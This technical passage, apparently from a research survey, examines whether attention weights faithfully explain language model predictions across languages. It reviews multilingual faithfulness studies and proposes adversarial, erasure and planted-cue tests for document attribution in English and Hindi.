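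A more direct test would use a model-consistent adversary, which here means a second model that gives the same answers while attending to different documents. Nobody appears to have trained one for context attribution. If such a model exists, simply averaging its attention weights would point to the wrong documents. AT2 might still find the right ones, because it could learn new coefficients from how removing text affects the second model.

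## Do the findings hold in languages other than English?

Tests in other languages give little sign that attention weights are much better or worse explanations than in English. The choice of model and task changes the results more than the language does. However, these tests work by deleting words or comparing the explanations of similar texts, and none repeats the adversarial searches of 2019.

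### What a language could change

Word order differs between languages. In "The film was not good", the negation comes just before the word it reverses. In the German "Der Film gefällt mir nicht" ("I don't like the film"), it comes at the end, two words after the verb. An encoder may therefore store the combined meaning at a different position, and attention can fall on a different word even if the model predicts the same sentiment.

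Inflection changes how much meaning one attention weight covers. The Turkish word "evlerimizden" means "from our houses", so it has one weight where the English phrase would have three.

The tokenizer, which divides a text into tokens before the model reads it, is a further complication. It keeps common words whole and splits others into pieces. A multilingual model shares one vocabulary among about 100 languages, so it usually splits more words. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, give the example of "desagradable", Spanish for "unpleasant". A Spanish model keeps it whole, while a multilingual one splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". The table uses invented weights to show how this could affect the phrase "servicio lento y desagradable" ("slow and unpleasant service").

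| Tokenizer | Attention weights | Top token |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | servicio 0.20, lento 0.30, y 0.10, desagradable 0.40 | desagradable |
| Multilingual | servicio 0.20, lento 0.30, y 0.10, desa 0.14, grada 0.13, ble 0.13 | lento |

Both models give the word "desagradable" 0.40 of their attention, but the second heat map shows the word in pieces, each of which looks less important than "servicio". Adding up the pieces' weights restores the total, but it can also exaggerate the importance of an irrelevant name that is split into five pieces.

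Splitting words into pieces also affects the tests. Deleting the token "desa" leaves two-thirds of the word's pieces, and the model may still recognise the word. An adversarial search could move a weight of 0.40 from "desa" to "ble" with little effect on the output, because the encoder has already mixed information among the pieces. The JSD between the two sets of weights would be 0.28, but a heat map of whole words would look the same.

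Finally, models differ in how much text they were trained on. The English BERT model that Zhao and Aletras tested was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, and its Hindi counterpart on 0.3 billion. If attention explains the Hindi model's predictions less well, the cause could be the smaller amount of training text rather than the language.

### Attention in five languages

Zhao and Aletras compared 12 models across English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Ten were monolingual, with one BERT and one RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, for each language. The other two were mBERT and XLM-R, the multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Zhao and Aletras trained each model on three tasks per language and applied five explanation methods, which by their count gave 2,400 evaluation cases.

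Two of the methods use attention. One uses the last layer's attention weights from the marker at the start of the text to each token. The other multiplies those weights by their gradients. The remaining three are integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a blank input.

To measure faithfulness, they adapted the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of DeYoung and colleagues, whose benchmark has "Simple English Reasoning" in its full name. Let $p(X)$ be the probability of the predicted label on the full text, $p(X \setminus R)$ the probability without the top-ranked tokens $R$, and $p(0)$ the probability on a blank input. Then, as long as blanking the input lowers the probability,

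$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(X) - p(X \setminus R))}{p(X) - p(0)}$$

If the probability is 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 without the top tokens and 0.5 on a blank input, the score is (0.9 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. They averaged this score over several cut-offs (the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens for most tasks) and divided the average by the score of a random ranking, so a result of 1 is no better than random. They rescaled sufficiency in a similar way, so that higher is better for both scores.

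Their main results average all five methods. The table is based on their full results and gives comprehensiveness for attention alone, averaged over the three tasks in each language.

| Language | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.70 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Chinese | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| French | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
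| Hindi | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

English comes first in every column, mainly because of its tasks. One English dataset is AG News, on which attention scored between 2.0 and 3.2. Two of the three English tasks use single texts, compared with one of three in every other language, and attention did better on single texts throughout. On single texts, it beat a random ranking by at least 10 per cent in 7 of 8 English combinations of model and dataset, and in 11 of 16 in other languages. On paired texts, it did so in 1 of 4 English combinations and 9 of 32 in other languages.

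This matches what DeYoung and colleagues found in English, so attention in BERT-like models seems to perform poorly on paired texts not only in English.

Attention also compares with other methods in much the same way across languages. On comprehensiveness, it beat integrated gradients in 6 of 12 combinations in English, 7 in Chinese, 8 in Spanish and 5 in French. Multiplying the weights by their gradients made almost no difference (1.567 instead of 1.573 for the French RoBERTa, for example), which is surprising because it helped a great deal in Liu and colleagues' test.

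### The same tasks in Spanish and French

The Spanish and French tests can be compared more closely because they use the same three kinds of data and the same two multilingual models, and their inference datasets are translations of the same sentence pairs. The table again shows comprehensiveness for attention.

| Task | mBERT, Spanish | mBERT, French | XLM-R, Spanish | XLM-R, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
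| Sentiment of product reviews | 1.90 | 2.15 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Natural language inference | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.23 |

The results are similar in Spanish and French but reverse when the model changes. In both languages, attention in mBERT is a good guide to the model's predictions about sentiment but useless for those about paraphrases. In XLM-R, it is useless for sentiment and somewhat helpful for paraphrases.

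Spanish and French are closely related, so this is an easy case. On the Hindi version of the inference data, attention scored 1.02 in mBERT and 1.11 in XLM-R, also close to the scores for the other two languages. But most of the inference scores are so near 1 that there is little room for differences between languages.

The monolingual models give less consistent results. On the same inference data, attention scored 1.53 in the French RoBERTa and 1.10 in the Spanish one. Those models differ in language, training text and tokenizer, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these.

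### Deleting tokens or perturbing them slightly

Zhao and Aletras mainly asked whether explanations are less faithful in multilingual models. On the ordinary scores, the results depended on the model family. Averaged over all methods, comprehensiveness in French was 1.51 for the monolingual RoBERTa and 1.055 for XLM-R. But mBERT scored higher than the monolingual BERT in every language except Hindi. For attention alone, mBERT's advantage wasn't statistically significant across the five languages (p = 0.26).

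They also used "soft" versions of both scores. The ordinary test deletes or keeps whole tokens, while the soft test perturbs every token by an amount that depends on its importance score. The soft test therefore needs no cut-off and uses the scores themselves instead of only their order. On soft comprehensiveness, the French gap almost disappeared, with the monolingual RoBERTa at 1.095 and XLM-R at 1.099.

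One possible reason is that the ordinary scores depend on the cut-off. When Zhao and Aletras kept only the top 10 per cent of tokens, attention was more sufficient in mBERT than in the Spanish BERT by 0.41. When they kept the top half, the difference was 0.03. In English, mBERT was 0.23 ahead at the first cut-off and 0.15 behind at the second. Splitting words into tokens could cause this, since the same percentage of tokens can cover a different share of the words in each model.

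But the soft scores may also be too insensitive to detect a difference. In one French comparison of the five methods across four models, all 20 soft comprehensiveness scores lay between 1.087 and 1.102, while the ordinary scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.67. A measure that gives nearly the same score to every method and model can't show that two of them are equally faithful. Zhao and Aletras cite earlier work in which the soft scores were more robust than the ordinary ones, but low sensitivity can also make a score robust.

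### Does word splitting explain the differences?

Zhao and Aletras suspect that tokenizers cause much of the gap between monolingual and multilingual models. XLM-R splits 26.1 per cent of English words into pieces, compared with 7.6 per cent for the English RoBERTa. To test the idea, they measured each model's fertility, the average number of pieces per word. The more a multilingual model's fertility exceeded that of its monolingual counterpart, the lower its comprehensiveness was relative to the counterpart's (correlation −0.91).

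That figure is based on six points, each comparing a monolingual model with a multilingual one, from two model families in English, Spanish and French. The three BERT pairs have small differences in fertility and favour the multilingual model, while the three RoBERTa pairs have larger differences and favour the monolingual one. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the contrast between the two families, which also differ in training data and model size.

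Hindi, which they left out, fits the explanation only in part. The Hindi RoBERTa splits 87 per cent of words and averages 3.67 pieces per word, while XLM-R averages only 1.52. Yet attention scored 1.15 in XLM-R and 1.07 in the Hindi RoBERTa, a smaller gap than we would expect if splitting made explanations much less faithful. The BERT pair fits better, because mBERT splits Hindi words more than the monolingual model does and attention scored lower in it.

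An experiment in French provides better evidence. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokenizer of the French RoBERTa. They also tested an English RoBERTa that other researchers had adapted to French with that tokenizer. The table shows the scores for attention.

| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.29 | 1.57 |
| English RoBERTa adapted to French | French | 1.24 | 1.31 |
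| XLM-R adapted to French | French | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.08 | 1.09 |

Switching XLM-R to the French tokenizer closed almost two-thirds of the gap in comprehensiveness, so the same network can look much more or less faithful depending on how it splits words. But the switch also required new embeddings for many tokens, and Zhao and Aletras tried it only in French, where the gap had been largest. The effect might be smaller in Spanish or Hindi.

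They propose model size as another cause, because explanations also became less sufficient with a larger XLM-R. For attention, the average gap in sufficiency between XLM-R and the monolingual RoBERTas grew from 0.07 to 0.20. But the gap in comprehensiveness, averaged over all methods, did not grow. Size is also hard to separate from vocabulary. The standard XLM-R has about twice as many parameters as the English RoBERTa, but both have the same number of layers and the same vector length. Almost all the extra parameters are embeddings for XLM-R's 250,000 tokens.

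Zhao and Aletras also inspected the highlighted words. The top tokens in multilingual models were more often pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and articles, while those in monolingual models were more often nouns and adjectives. Readers would probably find the nouns and adjectives more convincing. The erasure scores test whether they are also more faithful, and those results differed between the two model families.

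### Do translations get the same explanation?

If a model reasons in the same way about a sentence and its translation, an explanation method should highlight corresponding words in both. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) uses this as a test of faithfulness. The test avoids the main weakness of erasure, which is that it damages the text, because a translation is ordinary text.

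They trained mBERT and XLM-R on English inference data, then gave each model the same sentence pairs in English and in translation. For every version, they scored each word with an explanation method. A word-alignment program matched the foreign words to the English ones, and where several matched a single English word, they added up the scores. In one example, the scores of the German "20" and "Uhr" together correspond to the score of "8pm". The final measure is the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores:

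$$\rho = \frac{1}{C-1} \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{c \neq \text{en}} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho\big(\omega_{\text{en}}^{(i)},\, \bar{\omega}_{c}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of languages including English, $M$ is the number of examples, $\omega_{\text{en}}$ holds the scores of the English words, and $\bar{\omega}_c$ holds the scores carried over from language $c$. The main experiment used Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

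Zaman and Belinkov tested eight methods, but attention was not among them. The highest correlation, 0.72, came from multiplying the gradient by the input. This method gives a score to every entry of a word's embedding, and they combined these scores into one number by taking the length of the vector they form. When they took the average instead, so that positive and negative scores cancelled out, the correlation fell to 0.06. LIME's correlation was 0.04. Ordinary erasure scores barely distinguished the methods, which they attribute to noise from the damaged texts.

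A method can do well on their test without explaining the model's predictions. Layer activation, one of the methods tested, uses only the values inside one layer of the network. Its scores don't depend on which label the model predicts, but it still reached 0.70. A method can give consistent scores by tracking stable properties of words, such as how unusual they are. Attention could do well for the same reason. If a model attended heavily to the final full stop in every language, its attention weights would agree across translations without explaining its predictions.

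The results also varied by language:

| Language | Accuracy on inference | Consistency with English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Bulgarian | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Thai | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.83, so explanations are less consistent in languages the models handle poorly. There are only seven languages, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the top four and the bottom three. Among the bottom three, Thai has the highest accuracy and the lowest consistency.

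A low score can have causes other than unfaithful explanations. The model may use different cues in Thai and in English, and a faithful method should then highlight different words. The alignment program may also make more mistakes in some languages. Finally, the formula includes cases where the model labels a sentence and its translation differently, and there is no reason to expect the same explanation for both.

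### Rewording in Chinese and English

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the consistency of attention in Chinese and English separately. Their models had to fill in a missing word. They took the last layer's attention from the missing position, averaged it over the heads and added up the weights on the pieces of each word. They then reworded the text and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the words kept their order of importance.

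In Chinese, attention was more consistent than integrated gradients for all four models and all five kinds of question. Its consistency scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.47 to 0.80 for integrated gradients. Attention also agreed with the words that human annotators had marked at least as well as integrated gradients did. In English, however, integrated gradients agreed better with the annotators on questions about facts and arithmetic, for every model.

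This is the clearest sign in these studies that the comparison between attention and other methods may depend on the language. But the Chinese and English questions come from different sources, and the models differ. The models also gave few correct answers in some categories. The Chinese BERT filled in the right word in 7 per cent of factual questions and 1 per cent of arithmetic ones, so most explanations in those categories were of wrong answers. Consistency under rewording has the same weakness as consistency under translation, since weights that follow punctuation would also stay stable when a question is reworded.

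The results suggest that word order matters. In Chinese questions about word meaning, the consistency of RoBERTa's attention was 0.88 when the researchers altered unimportant words and 0.70 when they restructured the sentence, for example from passive to active. Accuracy also fell by 15 points after restructuring, so the model itself was probably processing the sentence differently.

### Agreement with readers

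An explanation could be equally faithful in two languages but more convincing in one. For *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) translated 250 English film-review sentences into Danish and Italian, and asked native speakers to mark the words that conveyed the sentiment. They compared these marks with explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which also perturbs the input. They didn't test attention. Agreement, combined across their measures, was 59.5 per cent in English, 59.3 in Italian and 57.5 in Danish.

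Some individual results differ more than these averages do. When mBERT was trained only on English, its accuracy was 81 per cent in English and 70 per cent in Danish, and LIME's agreement with the annotators' ranking of words fell from 54 to 42 per cent. XLM-R's scores fell much less on both measures. XLM-R was most accurate in English even when trained only on Danish or Italian, but its higher accuracy did not reliably come with closer agreement with the annotators.

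Newer work examines the evidence that large language models give for their own answers. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to label a text, copy out the words that supported the label, and write an explanation either in the language of the text or in English. The study covered English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Switching the language of the explanation hardly affected accuracy, but it changed which words the models copied out.

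On Hindi inference with Qwen, masking the words cited in the explanation changed the label in 72 per cent of cases when the explanation was in Hindi, but in only 46 per cent when it was in English. In Bengali, English explanations raised Qwen's agreement with human annotations from 0.38 to 0.51. An auditor who reads only English could therefore get evidence that looks better but matters less to the model's answer. These results don't measure attention weights, but they do mean that the output language is another factor that could differ between tests of explanations.

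### Languages and tests that are missing

In practice, researchers use attention to explain models in many languages. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 226 papers, lists studies that use it to interpret Russian sentiment models, Italian classifiers of medical reports, and models that remove names from mixed Chinese and English clinical text.

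There is much less research on whether such explanations are faithful, and it covers few languages. Of the papers on languages with plenty of online text, 30 per cent include Chinese, 16 per cent German and 10 per cent French. Only 8 per cent of all the papers cover languages with little online text, and these usually apply standard tools such as LIME and SHAP. Resck and colleagues note that most researchers apply existing methods to new languages without adapting them, and call for work to make attention explanations more faithful.

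Their section on attention mentions the debate over its value as an explanation but describes no adversarial test in another language. Zhao and Aletras, Shen and colleagues and the other multilingual studies didn't run one either. Moradi and colleagues' experiments on translation from German and Czech come closest, but they used fixed rules to replace the weights, without an adversary of either kind.

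There is even less evidence for answers drawn from documents. The survey cites one method that traces answers to sources that include German material, but it works by changing the input and doesn't use attention. The survey also cites Ferrando and Voita (2024), who reported that the important attention heads often differ between English and non-English tasks. A method that selects heads that find the right document for English questions might therefore miss it in another language, even in the same model.

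## What tests would be needed to carry the findings to a new task or language?

Nobody appears to have run the model-consistent adversary on answers drawn from several documents or in a language other than English. Running the 2019 code on new data would show little, because it is written for one attention layer and an output with two labels. Validation in a new setting takes six steps, and a bad result in an early step can make the later ones pointless.

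1. State the claim. It has to name the weights (which layers and heads, and how to combine them), the output they should explain, and whether the explanation should be faithful or only plausible. Bastings and Filippova also ask researchers to name the user and the goal. They cite a study in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster, which is a good result for that goal but no evidence of faithfulness.
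2. Check that the model needs its attention, with uniform or shuffled weights as in 2019. If it doesn't, an adversary will succeed trivially.
3. Train the model several times from different random starts. The differences between ordinary runs are the baseline that an adversary has to exceed.
4. Search for a model-consistent adversary, to learn whether the predictions alone determine the attention.
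5. Intervene on the trained model by removing or replacing what the weights rank highest, and compare the effect with a random choice of the same size. Positive evidence of faithfulness has to come from this step, since a model can have hard-to-replace weights that still rank the words wrongly.
6. Ask people whether they find the explanations convincing, and keep their answers out of the faithfulness score.

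A claim specific enough to test might be that the document that gets the most attention from the answer's words, averaged over 20 named heads, is the one whose removal lowers the answer's probability most.

### Adapting the adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model is trained to match a two-label output, but tiny differences add up over a language model's whole vocabulary. If each of 50,000 probabilities changes by one millionth, the total variation distance is 0.025. That exceeds the limit of 0.01 that Jain and Wallace set for classification, though no reader would notice the change. Requiring only that the same word rank first, as Moradi and colleagues did for translation, is too lenient.

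A better limit is the second model's own TVD at $\lambda = 0$, where it only has to copy predictions, because this shows roughly how well copying works at all. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments this TVD was 0.008 on the anemia notes and 0.032 on SST, so a single limit would not suit even these two classification tasks. An adversary whose TVD stays near the figure for its own task copies predictions almost as well despite its different attention.

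Some question-answering models output a span, meaning a start and an end position in the text. If "Kampala" occurs twice, two models can pick different occurrences and still give the same answer. The comparison should therefore add up the probabilities of all spans with the same wording:

$$P(a) = \sum_{(s,e)\,:\,\mathrm{text}(s,e)=a} P(s,e)$$

Here $P(s,e)$ is the probability of the span from position $s$ to $e$. Without the sum, the loss would penalise the adversary for moving from one mention to the other, which is one of the alternatives the search should find.

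When two models write freely, their texts soon diverge, and comparing their next words then means little. During training, both models should instead read the base model's answer $y$ and predict each of its $T$ words from the ones before. For an explanation that scores documents, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{TVD}\big(p_a(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_b(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(w_a, w_b), \qquad w(D) = \frac{s(D)}{\sum_{D'} s(D')}$$

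where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two models' next-word probabilities and $s(D)$ is whatever document score the explanation uses.

A low average total variation distance (TVD) can hide a large change at the one word that answers the question, so the results need to report that word's TVD separately. The adversary must also write answers on its own. If each word in a 50-word answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, about 40 per cent of answers will contain at least one changed word, and someone has to check whether those answers still mean the same thing.

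Researchers should compare document scores instead of token weights, because an adversary could move all the attention from one word to another in the same document. The JSD between the token weights would then reach its maximum of 0.69 while every document's score stayed the same. They should also report how often the top document changes, since users see which document ranks first.

The loss above uses the JSD instead of Wiegreffe and Pinter's KL term because KL keeps growing as the original weight shrinks. Moving all the attention to a token with an original weight of 0.001 gives a KL of 6.9, and moving it to one with an original weight of 0.000001 gives 13.8. A reader would see no difference between those two weights, but in a prompt of thousands of tokens, such differences could drive most of the optimisation.

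In a transformer, the adversary can also succeed easily by changing only the few heads that the explanation uses while other heads compensate. That would still be evidence against a heat map of those few heads, but not against one that averages all heads, so the test should report results for both.

### When the search finds nothing

A search for adversarial attention can easily miss a strong adversary, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results on SST show. With $\lambda = 0.00052$, the adversary's attention differed from the original by a JSD of only 0.150. With $\lambda = 0.000525$, the JSD was 0.514 at the same TVD of 0.036. A researcher who had stopped at the first value could have reported that attention on SST is hard to manipulate, although SST was the easiest of their datasets to manipulate.

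A report of a failed search for adversaries should give the whole curve of TVD against JSD, with every value of $\lambda$, the number of restarts and the length of training. The range of $\lambda$ has to extend far enough for the predictions to break down, because otherwise the search was too weak. The settings should also be chosen on validation data. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the best training epoch for SST by the loss on the test set, which may make those adversaries look slightly better than they would on new texts.

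The most informative addition is a test case where an adversary, meaning a model that attends differently but gives the same answers, must exist. In question answering, one can put two identical copies of the source document in the prompt and train a base model that attends mainly to the first. A model that attends to the second copy could give the same answers. If the search for an adversary fails here, its failure on the real data is uninformative. If it succeeds quickly here but fails on the real data with the same compute, that failure is some evidence that the real task constrains attention.

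Two easier searches would strengthen that evidence. One gives the adversary a specific target, such as a particular irrelevant document, instead of rewarding any difference. The other requires it to match the base model's accuracy instead of its individual mistakes. Even if both searches fail, they show only that no adversary was found within the stated budget. Wen and colleagues' report on SNLI and bAbI does not meet this standard.

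The computing required is an obstacle. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that they ran about 250 training commands of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on a single graphics card. Few groups could repeat that many runs with a model of several billion parameters, so searches are most likely to be weak on the models people use.

### What erasure leaves behind

The intervention step usually means erasing words from the text. Deleting them can reduce a film-review sentence to "gorgeous seductive", so the test may measure the effect of damaged text instead of lost evidence. Replacing them with words from other texts keeps the length natural, but the new words may themselves point to an answer.

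Whether a test deletes or replaces tokens can change its result. *ICE* compared the two methods in 28 combinations of model and English dataset, counting attention as supported if the tokens selected by attention beat random sets more than 55 per cent of the time. In five of the 28, the verdict depended on the method. The error can go in either direction. For Llama 3.2, replacement lowered attention's score on inference but raised it on IMDb, from 71 to 92 per cent. Masking, which puts a marker for unknown words in place of the deleted ones, was worse than both. In GPT-2 on SST, attention beat random sets 60 per cent of the time with deletion and 13 per cent with masking.

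A method called F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on damaged texts to make them familiar. *ICE* objects that the test then describes the fine-tuned model instead of the one in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training on damaged inputs from the start, which avoids this problem but doesn't help with existing models. Until there is a better solution, it is sensible to use two kinds of intervention and treat disagreement between their results as uncertainty.

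A random baseline is just as necessary. *ICE* also scored steps in the written reasoning of ten large models with and without such a baseline, in 120 comparisons. The two verdicts on comprehensiveness differed in 44 per cent of them. In 92 per cent of those disagreements, the raw score looked good but random removals did about as much damage. The exact share depends on the cut-offs, but a large drop in probability clearly isn't enough evidence by itself.

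Redundancy would remain a problem even if the reduced texts looked natural or the model were retrained on them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a retrained model may reach the same accuracy by using a different word. Removing words or documents in groups, as in the tests with planted passages, reduces the problem.

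The "soft" erasure that Zhao and Aletras used also removes different amounts of information for different explanations, because one method may concentrate its scores on a few tokens while another spreads them out. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for the expected information loss. More than one score is still needed, because the explanations that flip a decision with the fewest deletions can have the worst sufficiency, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

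Whole documents are easier to test than words because replacing one of five documents with another on an unrelated subject still leaves an ordinary five-document prompt. The score should be computed for the model's original answer, even if the replacement changes its top answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise keeps the original class fixed in its formal account of comprehensiveness.

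### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial examples to three English classification datasets. Each new example was a real text with invented tokens inserted, and those tokens alone determined its label. In the simplest version, one token was enough. In the others, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

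The model trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new texts with planted tokens correctly, so it had learned the rule. A model trained on the original data labelled only 50 per cent of these texts correctly, so nothing else in them indicated the label. An explanation method should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

Results from Bastings and colleagues, who did not test attention, undermine one of the standards that others have used to judge it. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranked the single planted token first in every text for an LSTM, but in only 29 per cent of SST texts for BERT. The length of the gradient found 87 to 100 per cent of the planted tokens in BERT, but only about half in most of the LSTM tests. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, found less than half. A rank correlation with "the gradient" therefore compares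 attention with a standard that may itself miss the deciding word, depending on the model and on how the gradient is converted into a score.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention in an LSTM like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They gave 12,000 English beer reviews random labels, so that no word predicted the label. Then they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A model could now beat 50 per cent accuracy only by using the articles. In two further versions, the articles in one half of the review matched the label and those in the other half were decoys. The table gives averages over 11 training runs, all with over 97 per cent accuracy.

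| Deciding articles | Share of words | Share of attention | Decoys' share of words | Decoys' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% | – | – |
| First half | 4.1% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | about 12.6% |

In the first version, the words that determined the answer got barely more attention than an even spread across all words would give them. In the last version, the decoys got as much attention as the real cues. One run of the second version put all its attention on the right articles, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points, so that result was luck. Someone who had trained only one model could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

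Zhou and colleagues say this settles the debate, at least for the modified reviews, but it does so only for heat maps of words. The LSTM may have moved the information to other positions, as in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with pronouns, and the weights might correctly show where the model picked it up. Any one article was also enough to predict the label, so the model had little need to attend to all of them. Repeating the test with one cue word per review and erasing hidden states would show how much of the failure comes from the weights.

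Planted cues work better for rejecting a method than for approving one. Chaszczewicz warns that success on data with a known answer may not carry over to real data, where models may rely on many weak signals. Testing on data with no cues is also useful. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used data in which neither words nor positions carried information about the label, and attribution methods still favoured particular words and positions.

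### Testing the tests

A measure of faithfulness needs validation too. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that measure $F$ ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ is more faithful. Random guessing would score 0.5.

It is hard to find pairs of explanations where we know which is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such pairs in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing facts a model had learned. In one version of the model, the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because it is Berlin" is faithful only to the first.

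In tests of seven measures on four tasks with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, none scored above chance (0.5) in every test. The most reliable measure, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored significantly above chance in five of eight tests. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen but only 0.280 with Gemma.

Some of these failures may come from the edits. In the analogy task, the model assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability in less than half of the pairs. Yes-or-no measures also scored close to zero, largely because they often give both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. Graded versions scored much higher.

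These measures assess explanations in words, so their scores don't apply to attention or to erasure tests of it. The method could still be applied to them by training two models to give the same answers from different documents, then checking which measures rate the correct document scores higher for each model.

Statistical significance cannot replace such a check. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that an outside criterion had already ranked for the faithfulness of their written reasoning. The two models' scores differed significantly on every measure, but one measure, which blocks attention between parts of the text, ranked them in the wrong order.

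Overlap can also mislead. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether five language models used the same internal features when they reasoned in writing as when they answered directly. A large causal effect was only 8 per cent more likely than usual when overlap was high. The study measured the effect by removing the shared features and, as a control, removing the same number of random features, which had almost no effect. Tests of attention heads could use the same control by removing an equal number of random heads.

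### Five documents in English and Hindi

Suppose we want to know whether attention identifies the source of an answer as well in Hindi as in English. *ICE* has the closest existing data, but for sentiment classification. The table shows how often the tokens with the most attention preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. A score of 50 per cent means they did no better than random.

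| Model | English, deletion | Hindi, deletion | Hindi, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| LFM2 | 45.4% | 62.3% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2% | 53.7% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2% | 44.6% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Mistral | 57.5% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek | 62.2% | 65.4% | No valid output |

Attention did better in Hindi for some models and worse for others, but the texts differed between the two languages, and that alone can change a result. GPT-2, for example, scored 15.8 per cent in French and 52.4 per cent in German on separate datasets, but 37.6 and 34.1 per cent on translations of the same English sentences.

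The new test therefore needs parallel data. It could use 1,000 questions with five short documents each, half written in English and half in Hindi, with people translating each half into the other language. The facts should be invented, such as the opening year of a bridge in a fictional town, so that the model can't answer from memory. Some questions should have the answer in one document, some should have it repeated in two, and some should require the model to combine information from two.

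A test across languages would fine-tune one multilingual model from five random seeds, keeping the architecture and training method the same for each language. Monolingual English and Hindi models of equal size, trained on equal amounts of text, would serve as controls. If Hindi does worse only in the multilingual model, the likely cause is how that model handles Hindi, perhaps its tokenizer, rather than the language itself.

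Tests must score whole words rather than tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer produces 2.5 times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same length of English, so a document's ten highest-scoring tokens would cover far fewer Hindi words. Adding up the weights on each word's pieces before taking the top ten words makes the two languages more comparable. Interventions should likewise remove whole words or documents. Splitting can't fully explain the Hindi scores, since GPT-2 splits Hindi most heavily of the models that *ICE* measured but had one of the best Hindi scores in the table.

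Accuracy needs to be similar in English and Hindi because Zaman and Belinkov found explanations less consistent in languages that models handle badly. Fine-tuning the English model on less data could lower its accuracy to the Hindi level. A second analysis could use only questions that the model answers correctly in both languages, though these will be the easier ones.

The test should run each question five times, rotating the documents so that each appears once in every position and position effects average out. With two languages and five seeds, this produces 50,000 sets of document scores for the multilingual model. The main result is how often the document with the most attention is also the document whose replacement lowers the answer's probability most. Guessing would pick that document 20 per cent of the time. When two documents contain the same fact, the test has to replace both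 together.

A test with a planted cue can check the method. The five documents all give different answers, and an invented word marks the one to trust. A model trained on such examples should get nearly all of them right, while an untrained one should get about 20 per cent. The correct explanation is then known to be the marked document, so it matters less which of its words carries the information, although the hidden states of later documents can still contain information from earlier ones.

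A test of plausibility in Hindi should have Hindi speakers judge the highlights. Zaman and Belinkov produced highlights in other languages by projecting English ones through word alignments. This takes little work, but the resulting highlights mostly reflect what convinced English readers.

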